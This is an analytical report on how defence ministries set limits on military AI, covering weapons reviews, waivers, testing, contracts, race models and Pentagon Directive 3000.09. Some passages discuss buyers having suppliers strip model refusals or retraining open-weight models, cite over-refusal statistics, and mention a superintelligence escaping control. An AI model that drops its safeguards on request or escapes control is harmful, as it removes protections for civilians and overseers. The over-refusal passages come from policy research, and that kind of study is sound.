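# How Military and State Buyers Decide What Limits to Put on AI Systems

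## What a buyer can limit, and at which stage of a purchase

In government procurement of artificial intelligence (AI), ministries, armed forces and intelligence services acquire AI systems, mostly from private companies. These systems range from software that sorts paperwork to software that picks out buildings for an air strike. A ministry buying such a system must decide what the system may not do, how reliable it must be before anyone depends on it, and when a person must make the decision. The number and strictness of these limits make up the system's constraint level.

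No single official sets that level. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides a typical military purchase into six phases: assessing the operational need, specifying technical requirements, inviting bids, selecting a supplier, managing the contract and delivery, and review. With software, these phases often overlap and repeat. Law and the ministry's own rules set some limits before the purchase starts, and others take effect only once soldiers or officials use the system.

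### Ethical limits, safety limits and the systems they apply to

An ethical limit rules out a use, such as tracking the country's own citizens, however well the system performs. A safety limit sets how reliable the system must be before it can be used, for example by capping how often it may mistake a lorry for a tank. Some rules can be either, depending on the reason behind them. A ministry may require an officer to approve every strike because it believes a machine should never take a life on its own, or only because today's software makes too many mistakes. If mistakes are the only reason, the ministry ought to drop the rule once the software makes fewer of them than the officers do, and a supplier has a strong incentive to argue that it already does.

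Much of the debate about limits concerns autonomous weapon systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines these as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when sensor readings match a general target profile, so the user cannot know beforehand exactly whom or what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC notes that such weapons need not contain AI, since air-defence systems that run on simple, rule-based software can qualify.

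A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans while a human formally decides. In practice it can differ little from an autonomous weapon, since an officer may approve every item on a list without checking. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that these systems fall below the threshold of lethal autonomy, that armies already use them to generate targets, and that neither policy nor law has dealt properly with the harm to civilians. A ministry that wants fewer limits can therefore buy much of the same capability under lighter rules by keeping a human to give formal approval.

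### Law and the weapons review

Legislatures and treaty parties set the most durable limits, and anyone can read them. The law of war covers all means and methods of warfare, including AI, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*. But it sets general standards, such as the rule against civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military gain, and specifies no error rates. Domestic law can set even fewer limits. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, argued that Congress had imposed some reporting duties but no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue, and that only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president.

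The law applies during the purchase itself, through the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) sets out the steps in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies, then whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts the weapon, then whether a general rule does, judging by normal or expected use, not possible misuse. The reviewer can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that, in tests, distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but far worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer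 could then give commanders a checklist of the conditions for using it.

The review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but outsiders know of fewer than 20 that carry out reviews. The United States and Israel never joined but do carry them out, though the US does so as a matter of policy and could stop without breaking the treaty. A standing committee or a single official may conduct the review, and states usually keep the results secret. The scope is also disputed. Buchan argues that software that feeds the targeting process counts as a "means" of warfare and needs a review, but software for mapping terrain does not. The US reviews only weapons and weapon systems, which leaves more room to treat a decision-support system as outside the review's scope.

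Article 36 requires a legal review, which need not consider whether the weapon is ethical or efficient. A buyer cannot rely on a review by the seller or another state, and must review the system again when a material change alters what it does. Buchan thinks this duty does not amount to continuous review, while Australia says it will review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

### Internal rules and waivers

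A ministry's own directives rank below the law. A minister or senior official can issue them quickly, and a successor can rewrite them without a vote. For example, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons and approval by senior officials, but Rosen notes that it is internal policy and isn't backed by statute.

Officials can also leave a rule in force and excuse a particular project from it by granting a waiver, which is written permission to skip a required review or safeguard, usually for urgent need. Any organisation that fights wars probably needs something like this, but somebody competent must judge the requests. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns of a gap between the authority to grant waivers and the capacity to oversee them, as retirements, buyouts and staff cuts shrink the acquisition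 workforce. Outsiders can often read the directive, but to know how much it restrains anyone, they would also need the number of waivers and the reasons for them.

### Specification and acceptance tests

The ministry's technical staff turn general principles into requirements, which Goussac and Boulanin say should be "explicit, testable and contractable" before the ministry invites bids. Safeguards are hard to add later because designers settle the training data, software architecture and means of human oversight early. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), an article by Anke Allenhöfer, counsel at a defence technology company, separates mandatory criteria, which a bidder must meet to avoid elimination, from weighted ones, which only add points. Allenhöfer would make compliance with the law of war mandatory, broken into verifiable requirements,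 and give points for qualities such as explainability and robustness. The weights matter because a cheap, brittle product can still win if robustness earns only five points in a hundred.

AI systems are harder to test than conventional hardware such as missiles. Conventional hardware gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can repeat their measurements. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) observes that the behaviour of AI systems may vary with inputs and operating conditions, which makes exhaustive testing infeasible. Formal proofs of reliability are difficult to apply to machine learning, and trials give only a partial picture. A system may even score well because of something accidental in the test data, and nobody can predict when it will fail without knowing why it succeeds. The buyer must either wait for the kind of assurance that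 conventional hardware offers or accept a new measure of what is good enough.

This makes it easy to loosen limits quietly at the test stage. An official can drop a bad-weather trial or raise the permitted error rate without changing any law or directive, and outsiders rarely see the results. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want states to keep the ability to check suppliers' claims independently, either in-house or through a trusted third party. Legislators can also loosen limits at this stage. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill criticised a 2025 US defence bill that would have cut back testing requirements and the data suppliers must disclose.

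### Contract terms, refusals and supervision

Contracting officers and the supplier's lawyers write the terms on use, and the purchasing route affects which terms they can include. The most common US federal route treats AI as ordinary commercial software, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Many military AI deals appear to use a more flexible "other transaction" agreement, which lies outside the main federal procurement regulation. Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the limits and the dispute procedure in these agreements are whatever the two sides negotiate.

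A contractual ban is slow to enforce. Under a conventional US contract, a supplier that objects to a use must typically keep performing and seek a remedy afterwards, usually money. If the clause only refers to existing law, the government interprets that law first. An "any lawful use" clause overrides the supplier's own restrictions. If the model reaches the military inside another company's platform, a separate agreement between the two companies may govern its use. The parties can amend the terms by agreement, and the public seldom sees the full text.

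A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, usually in line with its usage policy (the published rules on what customers may not do with the model), and can add filters that block answers while the model is running. Tillipman thinks these technical controls may achieve what contract terms cannot, because they can block prohibited conduct when someone attempts it. The developer initially decides which controls to include, but a buyer can demand a version without them. A buyer with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can retrain it without asking the developer. Outsiders can test the public version of a model but not the version on a classified network.

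Commanders and analysts exercise the last point of control by supervising the system in operation. They may have to follow conditions set in the weapons review, keep logs, or check each recommendation against other intelligence. Training matters because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. A commander can quickly loosen supervision by giving analysts more cases and less time, without anyone outside the unit knowing.

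### One purchase at two settings

Suppose a ministry buys a decision-support system, a model that scores the buildings in a city by how likely they are to be military objectives and passes those with high scores to analysts.

| Point of control | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Law and weapons review | Lawyers review the model as a means of warfare and attach conditions | The ministry classes it as ordinary software and skips the review |
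| Internal rules | Only the minister can grant a waiver | The project manager can grant one |
| Specification and tests | Independent testers use data from the city itself and retest after updates | The ministry accepts the supplier's figures |
| Contract | Buildings only, no tracking of individuals | Any lawful use |
| Refusals | The model gives no score for hospitals or schools | The supplier removes all refusals |
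| Supervision | An analyst spends at least ten minutes on each building | No minimum time |

Real purchases combine entries from different columns. For example, a ministry might use the strict contract with the loose tests. The contract restricts the model to buildings, requires human approval of each strike, and requires at least 90% of the buildings flagged in the acceptance test to be military. The supplier runs the test on 200 buildings, half of them military. The model flags 90 of the 100 military buildings and wrongly flags 5 of the 100 civilian ones. About 95% of its flags (90 of 95) are correct, so the ministry accepts delivery.

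The city has 10,000 buildings, of which 200 are military. At the same error rates as in the test, the model flags 180 military buildings and 490 civilian ones (5% of 9,800), so only 27% of its flags are now right. The share is lower because the test used a different mix of buildings, and nobody has breached the contract. Analysts then have to catch the wrong flags. Checking all 670 flagged buildings takes them about 112 hours at ten minutes each but only 11 at one minute each, and the faster review still meets the requirement for human approval on paper.

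A ministry could also do the opposite, signing an "any lawful use" contract but testing rigorously on local data. It would get a model that makes few mistakes, and it could use that model for any purpose its own lawyers called lawful, including tracking individuals.

### What the limits cost

Those 112 hours matter because a mobile launcher may have left by the time an analyst reaches it. Delays also build up earlier in the purchase. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. By contrast, two AI companies told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin add that in wartime an opponent can cancel an advantage in AI within months. A safeguard that takes a year may therefore produce a well-tested system that no longer works against the enemy.

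Conditions on use also reduce what a system can do. If Buchan's armed vehicle is restricted to good weather, for example, it can't be used in a storm. Careful training data and long trials cost money. The Lieber Institute article warns that where buyers look mainly at price, schedule and performance, companies that invest in safeguards can lose out to those that do not.

Refusals are the drawback of limits that soldiers encounter most directly, and the evidence on them conflicts sharply. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic queries that a model might classify as unsafe. The 31 public models tested answered between 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) and 66.7% (DeepSeek R1) of the queries. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so benefits if general-purpose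 ones look unfit, and they chose queries that models were likely to refuse. The results therefore show that the problem exists, but not how often it comes up in daily work.

On *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of questions on military law and doctrine, DeepSeek R1 refused only 1.3% of questions, compared with 25.8% of the veterans' queries, so the refusal rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. The few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when a soldier may open fire or how to handle detainees. But DeepSeek R1's average accuracy was 92.6%, which suggests that wrong answers were several times as common as refusals. An officer who gets a refusal can ask someone else, but may not notice a wrong answer.

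## What theory predicts when rivals trade safety for speed

When a ministry with a rival considers an extra year of trials, it has to weigh what the rival will do in that year as well as whether the results are worth the delay. Economists and political scientists study this problem with race models, mathematical models in which rivals trade safety for a better chance of being first. These models are mostly about competition for one very large prize, such as the first atomic bomb or the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Buying a drone or a targeting tool is a much smaller contest, so the models' results apply only partly.

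### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that several later papers extend. In it, n rivals compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a rival down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

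A working system is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much each side dislikes the other's win. At e = 0 nobody minds who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The rivals' capabilities vary over a range μ, and the larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution gains a rival at most one point, which seldom changes who wins if capabilities range over ten points.

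Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no rival can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the rivals know.

Suppose nobody knows any capability, even their own. All n rivals then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost arises in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, because a disaster is now more likely by ε. That cost is ε/n. Setting gain equal to cost gives

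s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

With two rivals, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each rival chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five rivals, the safety level falls to 0.2. If two rivals halve their enmity to 0.5, the safety level rises to 1 and the risk of disaster falls to zero.

Now suppose everyone knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second rival by Δ. The second rival can still overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, and it then expects about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it expects s(1 − e). The leader can afford precautions up to the point where these two amounts are equal, which gives

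s = min(1, Δ/e).

A leader with a lead of 0.3 and total enmity chooses a safety level of 0.3, which carries a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 with the same lead.

In the remaining case each rival knows only its own capability. Its safety level is that capability divided by e(n − 1) + 1, again with a maximum of 1, so weak rivals take the largest risks. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

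| Rivals (n) | Capability range (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is always lowest when no rival knows any capabilities, including its own. If each knows only its own, a reckless winner must be a weak one, which can happen only if all the others are weak too. If all capabilities are known, the winner may be reckless whenever the top two are close in capability. A wider range of capabilities makes both situations rarer, but the chance that every rival is weak falls faster than the chance of a close contest, so private knowledge is safer when the range is wide. When the range is narrow and enmity is moderate, open knowledge is safer because a rival that can see it is well behind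 stops trying.

In a purchase, enmity corresponds roughly to the threat a ministry perceives, and s to the safety limits that delay a system or reduce its performance. The model does not cover ethical limits that do neither. A ban on tracking the country's own citizens does not hinder the country in a contest with a foreign army, so rivalry alone gives no reason to lift it, unless the filters that enforce the ban also interfere with soldiers' work.

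### What rivals know about each other

The highest score always wins in the basic model, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), and the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

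where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The number m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 98% of the time if m = 20. As m grows without limit, the results with public information become those of Armstrong and colleagues, including the safety level of Δ/e for the leader.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that cutting safety does more to improve a state's odds of winning. When it barely improves the odds, states don't do it. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In the paper's main example, this knowledge makes them safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and less safe when it is above.

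The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US government was confident that a bomb could be built soon. It spent heavily and later went ahead with the first test, although physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

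The missile race of the 1950s shows how false beliefs about a rival's progress can speed up a race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears, because a country can build many missiles quickly without skipping safety work. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the theory, so they cannot test it.

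Two extensions of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to ordinary military buying. The first drops the assumption that only the winner fields a system, since in practice both armies do and either can cause an accident. When the loser's choices also affect the danger and enmity is high, both sides take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. The second covers governments that mind disasters less, as Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to. Such a government chooses less safety, and a democracy racing against it also chooses less than it would against another democracy.

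### Leaders, laggards and the side effects of safety research

In those models each state chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over many periods, so states can wait. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 the technology is safe. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster.

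A state that is behind its rival can be more reckless than one that is level with it. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, and deploying its crude system has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, a 39% chance of winning and a 50% chance of doing nothing. If a disaster is worth −1, a win 0 and a loss to the rival −e, where e measures enmity, then deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.5e and waiting is worth −e. The laggard therefore deploys whenever e exceeds 0.22. If the system had only a 9% chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, e would have to exceed 0.55. A laggard that might still catch up has more reason to wait, so it would deploy only if enmity were higher.

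A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy is the most dangerous competitor. If it catches up, the shared risk can fall, because it can then achieve the same performance more safely. If the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting safety, or does not much mind losing, it holds back and the risk is lower. The leader may also rush to finish before the laggard causes an accident.

The paper also finds that making a technology safer can raise the total risk, because states may respond by deploying versions they would otherwise have left alone. Economists call this risk compensation. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, if each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back while one is ahead and use only the weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

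If research cuts that chance from 21% to 16%, the probability that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17% under the example's other settings. Further improvements reduce the risk, because the states are already deploying everything they have. The figures come from chosen inputs and don't estimate the danger of any real weapon, but the mechanism has a counterpart in procurement. A ministry that receives a more accurate targeting model can use it to hit fewer civilians or to cut the time analysts spend on each building. Stafford and colleagues suggest that partial advances could lead governments to field autonomous weapons they had held back for fear of mistakes.

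They do not conclude that researchers should stop, or that outsiders should help laggards catch up. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in their model, which makes it a better aim where possible. A companion paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), examines a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the prize is large, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

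### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models differ mainly on whether rivals who understand the danger would still race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best for each side whatever the other does. It defines each state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Since safety work slows capability, any state that pauses alone loses security, and both sides end up at the lowest safety level that still works. This result follows almost directly from the definition of security, because the formula leaves out shared disasters.

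*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma instead. Both sides would prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. Verification and reassurance are therefore much more valuable than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state would cheat even if it were sure the other side was complying.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, show that the same model can produce either situation. Two states choose whether to pause or race towards artificial superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, a figure that they base on surveys of AI researchers. Let C be the cost of catastrophe, measured against a safe victory worth 1. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little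 technical uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds:

- Below C = 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races, so trust decides the outcome.
- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

The thresholds fall if the winner gains less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. When capabilities are unequal, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

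The model has only two players and no repeated moves, and it treats each state as one rational actor. Most of the group's evidence that governments are becoming more worried dates from 2023 and 2024. Statements of concern also don't show how much military advantage a government would give up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment, and says its results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading system gets ahead of it. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced together and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. Racing then adds five percentage points of growth a year, so keeping pace is better for both only if the disaster risk from racing is equivalent to at least 5% a year. Above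 that level, each firm may still race because it fears the other will, and racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is higher still.

Pacing also becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armed forces hide far more than firms do. But in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that shared risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

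The theory's weak point for military purchases is the size of the shared disaster. A target-recognition model that mistakes lorries for tanks does not threaten both sides the way a superintelligence that escapes control would, so fear of a common catastrophe does much less to restrain the model's buyers.

### Objections to applying the models

An unsafe weapon may harm its owner first, so armies have reason to avoid drones that crash or turn on their own troops. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objected to the basic model on similar grounds, arguing that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. Stafford and colleagues tested a version in which the disaster harms only the state that deployed the technology. Their main results held, because the fear of losing still makes the risk worth taking. As a historical example, they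 cite the US military's rapid move from biplanes to jets in the Second World War, during which aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

Self-interest probably protects some limits better than others. A ministry has a strong reason to keep tests that prevent its own soldiers' deaths. It has a weaker reason to keep tests that prevent an AI system from flagging a civilian building in an enemy city as a target, since the people inside have no say in the purchase. The theoretical models count a disaster as a loss to the buyer, so they may understate how readily a buyer will drop limits that protect only outsiders.

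Another objection is that competition in military AI never ends, because opponents soon adapt to each update. Losing one round therefore does little harm, which the basic model represents as low enmity. With two rivals, μ = 1 and e = 0.1, the formula for rivals who know nothing gives full safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept the point for conventional weapons. They expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners on the next fighter jet or tank, because coming second is only slightly worse than coming first.

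War weakens this objection because losing even a short round can mean losing territory and lives. Repeated rounds can also erode limits through what Armstrong and colleagues describe as a ratchet, in which each side trims its precautions a little in response to the other. Other states may join in. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems after drones proved decisive in Ukraine. Stafford and colleagues concede that a race without an end would differ from theirs. In such a race, they would expect corner-cutting to peak when one side is about to pull so far ahead that the other gives up.

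The third objection is that states may be wrong to believe they are in a race. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI does not amount to an arms race, but he worried that states that believed in one would cut corners on testing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise describes the race as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States. It warns of a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response seems to confirm the first state's fear.

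This criticism doesn't refute the models, because a rival's progress affects a buyer only through the buyer's beliefs about it. But if those beliefs are false, better intelligence might restore the limits more easily than any treaty. The missile race gives some reason to doubt this, because the United States discovered in 1961 that it was ahead but still expanded from about 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. A programme can continue after the fear behind it has faded because it has gained contractors, budgets and political supporters.

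Even a real race does not necessarily justify dropping limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines whether giving up regulation to win an AI race would significantly improve national security. If both sides drop the same safeguards, neither gains much of a lead and both end up with less reliable systems. Because of the trust dilemma, that argument will not persuade a ministry that expects its rival to drop them anyway.

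Competition within a state can also weaken limits on AI. Roussel and colleagues note that politicians compete in election cycles that reward short-term decisions. Suppliers compete with each other too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms moves its resources towards speed. A state may therefore drop a limit because a minister wants to look tough or a company wants the contract, and cite the foreign rival mainly as a justification.

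### Threat and public support for autonomous weapons

If domestic politics matters, so does how voters respond to threats. Earlier polls asked about autonomous weapons in general and found widespread opposition. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments on the American public that varied the circumstances, published in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). People were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops.

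Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause and effect than an ordinary poll, and the direction of the effect fits the race models. But the question was hypothetical, so respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and someone who supports developing a weapon may still want it tested properly.

Sarah Kreps and colleagues came closer to the question of safety in *Exploring the Artificial Intelligence "Trust Paradox"* (2023). They asked Americans about AI in armed drones, police surveillance, surgery, self-driving cars and social media moderation, and found that people were willing to use systems they did not trust. The reasons included fear of missing out and hope that later versions would improve. A procurement official could reason the same way, but both studies sampled the public, so neither shows what officials do with a real budget.

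### Predictions for real purchases

The theory is useful here only if actual purchases could contradict it. Four predictions follow.

1. Safety limits should loosen when a buyer comes to see a rival as more threatening, and tighten again when it learns that the rival is weaker than it thought. Official language is poor evidence of this, including the Pentagon's statement that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. If limits change mainly when a new government takes office, with no change in the threat, domestic politics explains more than rivalry does.

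2. Buyers should first drop the limits that cost time or performance, such as long trials and slow human review, and keep the ones that cost neither. A ministry that fights hard to remove a limit with no military cost probably has another motive, such as refusing to let a supplier dictate policy.

3. Buyers that are behind but still able to compete should cut the most corners. Those with a comfortable lead, or with no hope of catching up, should keep more of their limits. A leader that loosens its rules as fast as its pursuers would count against the models, unless it believes that its lead is small or about to vanish.

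4. When a system becomes more reliable, buyers under threat should spend part of the improvement on wider use or less supervision. The prediction fails if error rates fall while the permitted uses and the minutes of human review per target stay the same.

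## How the Pentagon's own rules changed, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon publishes many of its rules on military AI, so its record is a first check on these predictions. From 2012 to 2024, US officials mostly added to the rules. They created a special review for autonomous weapons, adopted five ethical principles and banned certain uses of AI in national security. In 2026 President Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, withdrew some of these rules, ordered others rewritten and told officials to remove whatever slowed AI deployment. They could do most of this by signing memoranda, because few of the rules were in statute.

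### The review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest public version (2023) keeps the basic approach of the 2012 version, which requires designers to leave the people who command or operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, contrary to common belief. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the directive's standard for human judgment was vague on purpose, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. A commander can therefore meet the standard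 by deciding carefully when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

An official applying the directive first checks whether it covers the system. The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system. It probably would not cover the model that scored buildings in the earlier example, even though that model's output leads to air strikes.

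The directive also distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a type of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests this distinction with the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. If they may, the weapon is choosing targets much as an autonomous one does, without having gone through the stricter review.

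Four kinds of weapon skip that review and go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attack
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming

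"Operator-supervised" means that a person can stop an engagement. The last three exemptions apply only to attacks on equipment, so a weapon that selects human targets on its own always needs senior review.

Every other autonomous weapon needs two approvals. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer, must all approve it. They examine the design and the plans. The weapon must keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

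Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research in the review. The three officials require evidence that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy attempts to confuse it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly when it goes wrong. If the department later makes substantial changes to the algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment, both reviews start again.

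In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence for a waiver. The waiver covers the two senior reviews but not the testing duties or the legal review, which other parts of the directive require. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers, and nobody has to publish them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in armed drone operations.

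According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a list of ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Its main effect was to turn a vague process into one that a programme office could complete. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the 2016 survey experiments, was in charge of the revision at the Pentagon and considered the original approach sound. The clearer procedure may even have encouraged autonomous weapons, since an office that does not know how to get approval has a reason not to apply.

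Sometimes the directive is almost all that keeps a weapon semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 the chief executive of Anduril, the US company that makes it, said an operator still made the final decision to strike. The directive forbids commanders to switch such a weapon to an unapproved use, but a new policy could remove the human decision without the military buying new hardware.

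That policy is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The department had still not released a new version in late September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, which draws on the Washington Post.

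Meanwhile, the department is preparing to buy far more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together and begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners want special purchasing powers from Congress, but wrote that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not provide them.

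### The 2020 principles and the 2024 framework

In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- **Responsible:** staff use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand how the system works and can audit its data and design.
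- **Reliable:** each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** staff can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

The 2023 directive made these principles binding on weapons that contain AI. Most are so general that no one can tell when a system has failed to meet them. The fourth is more concrete, but it fits general-purpose language models badly. Testers can check whether software recognises tanks, but they have no short list of uses to test for a chatbot that three million people may use for almost anything.

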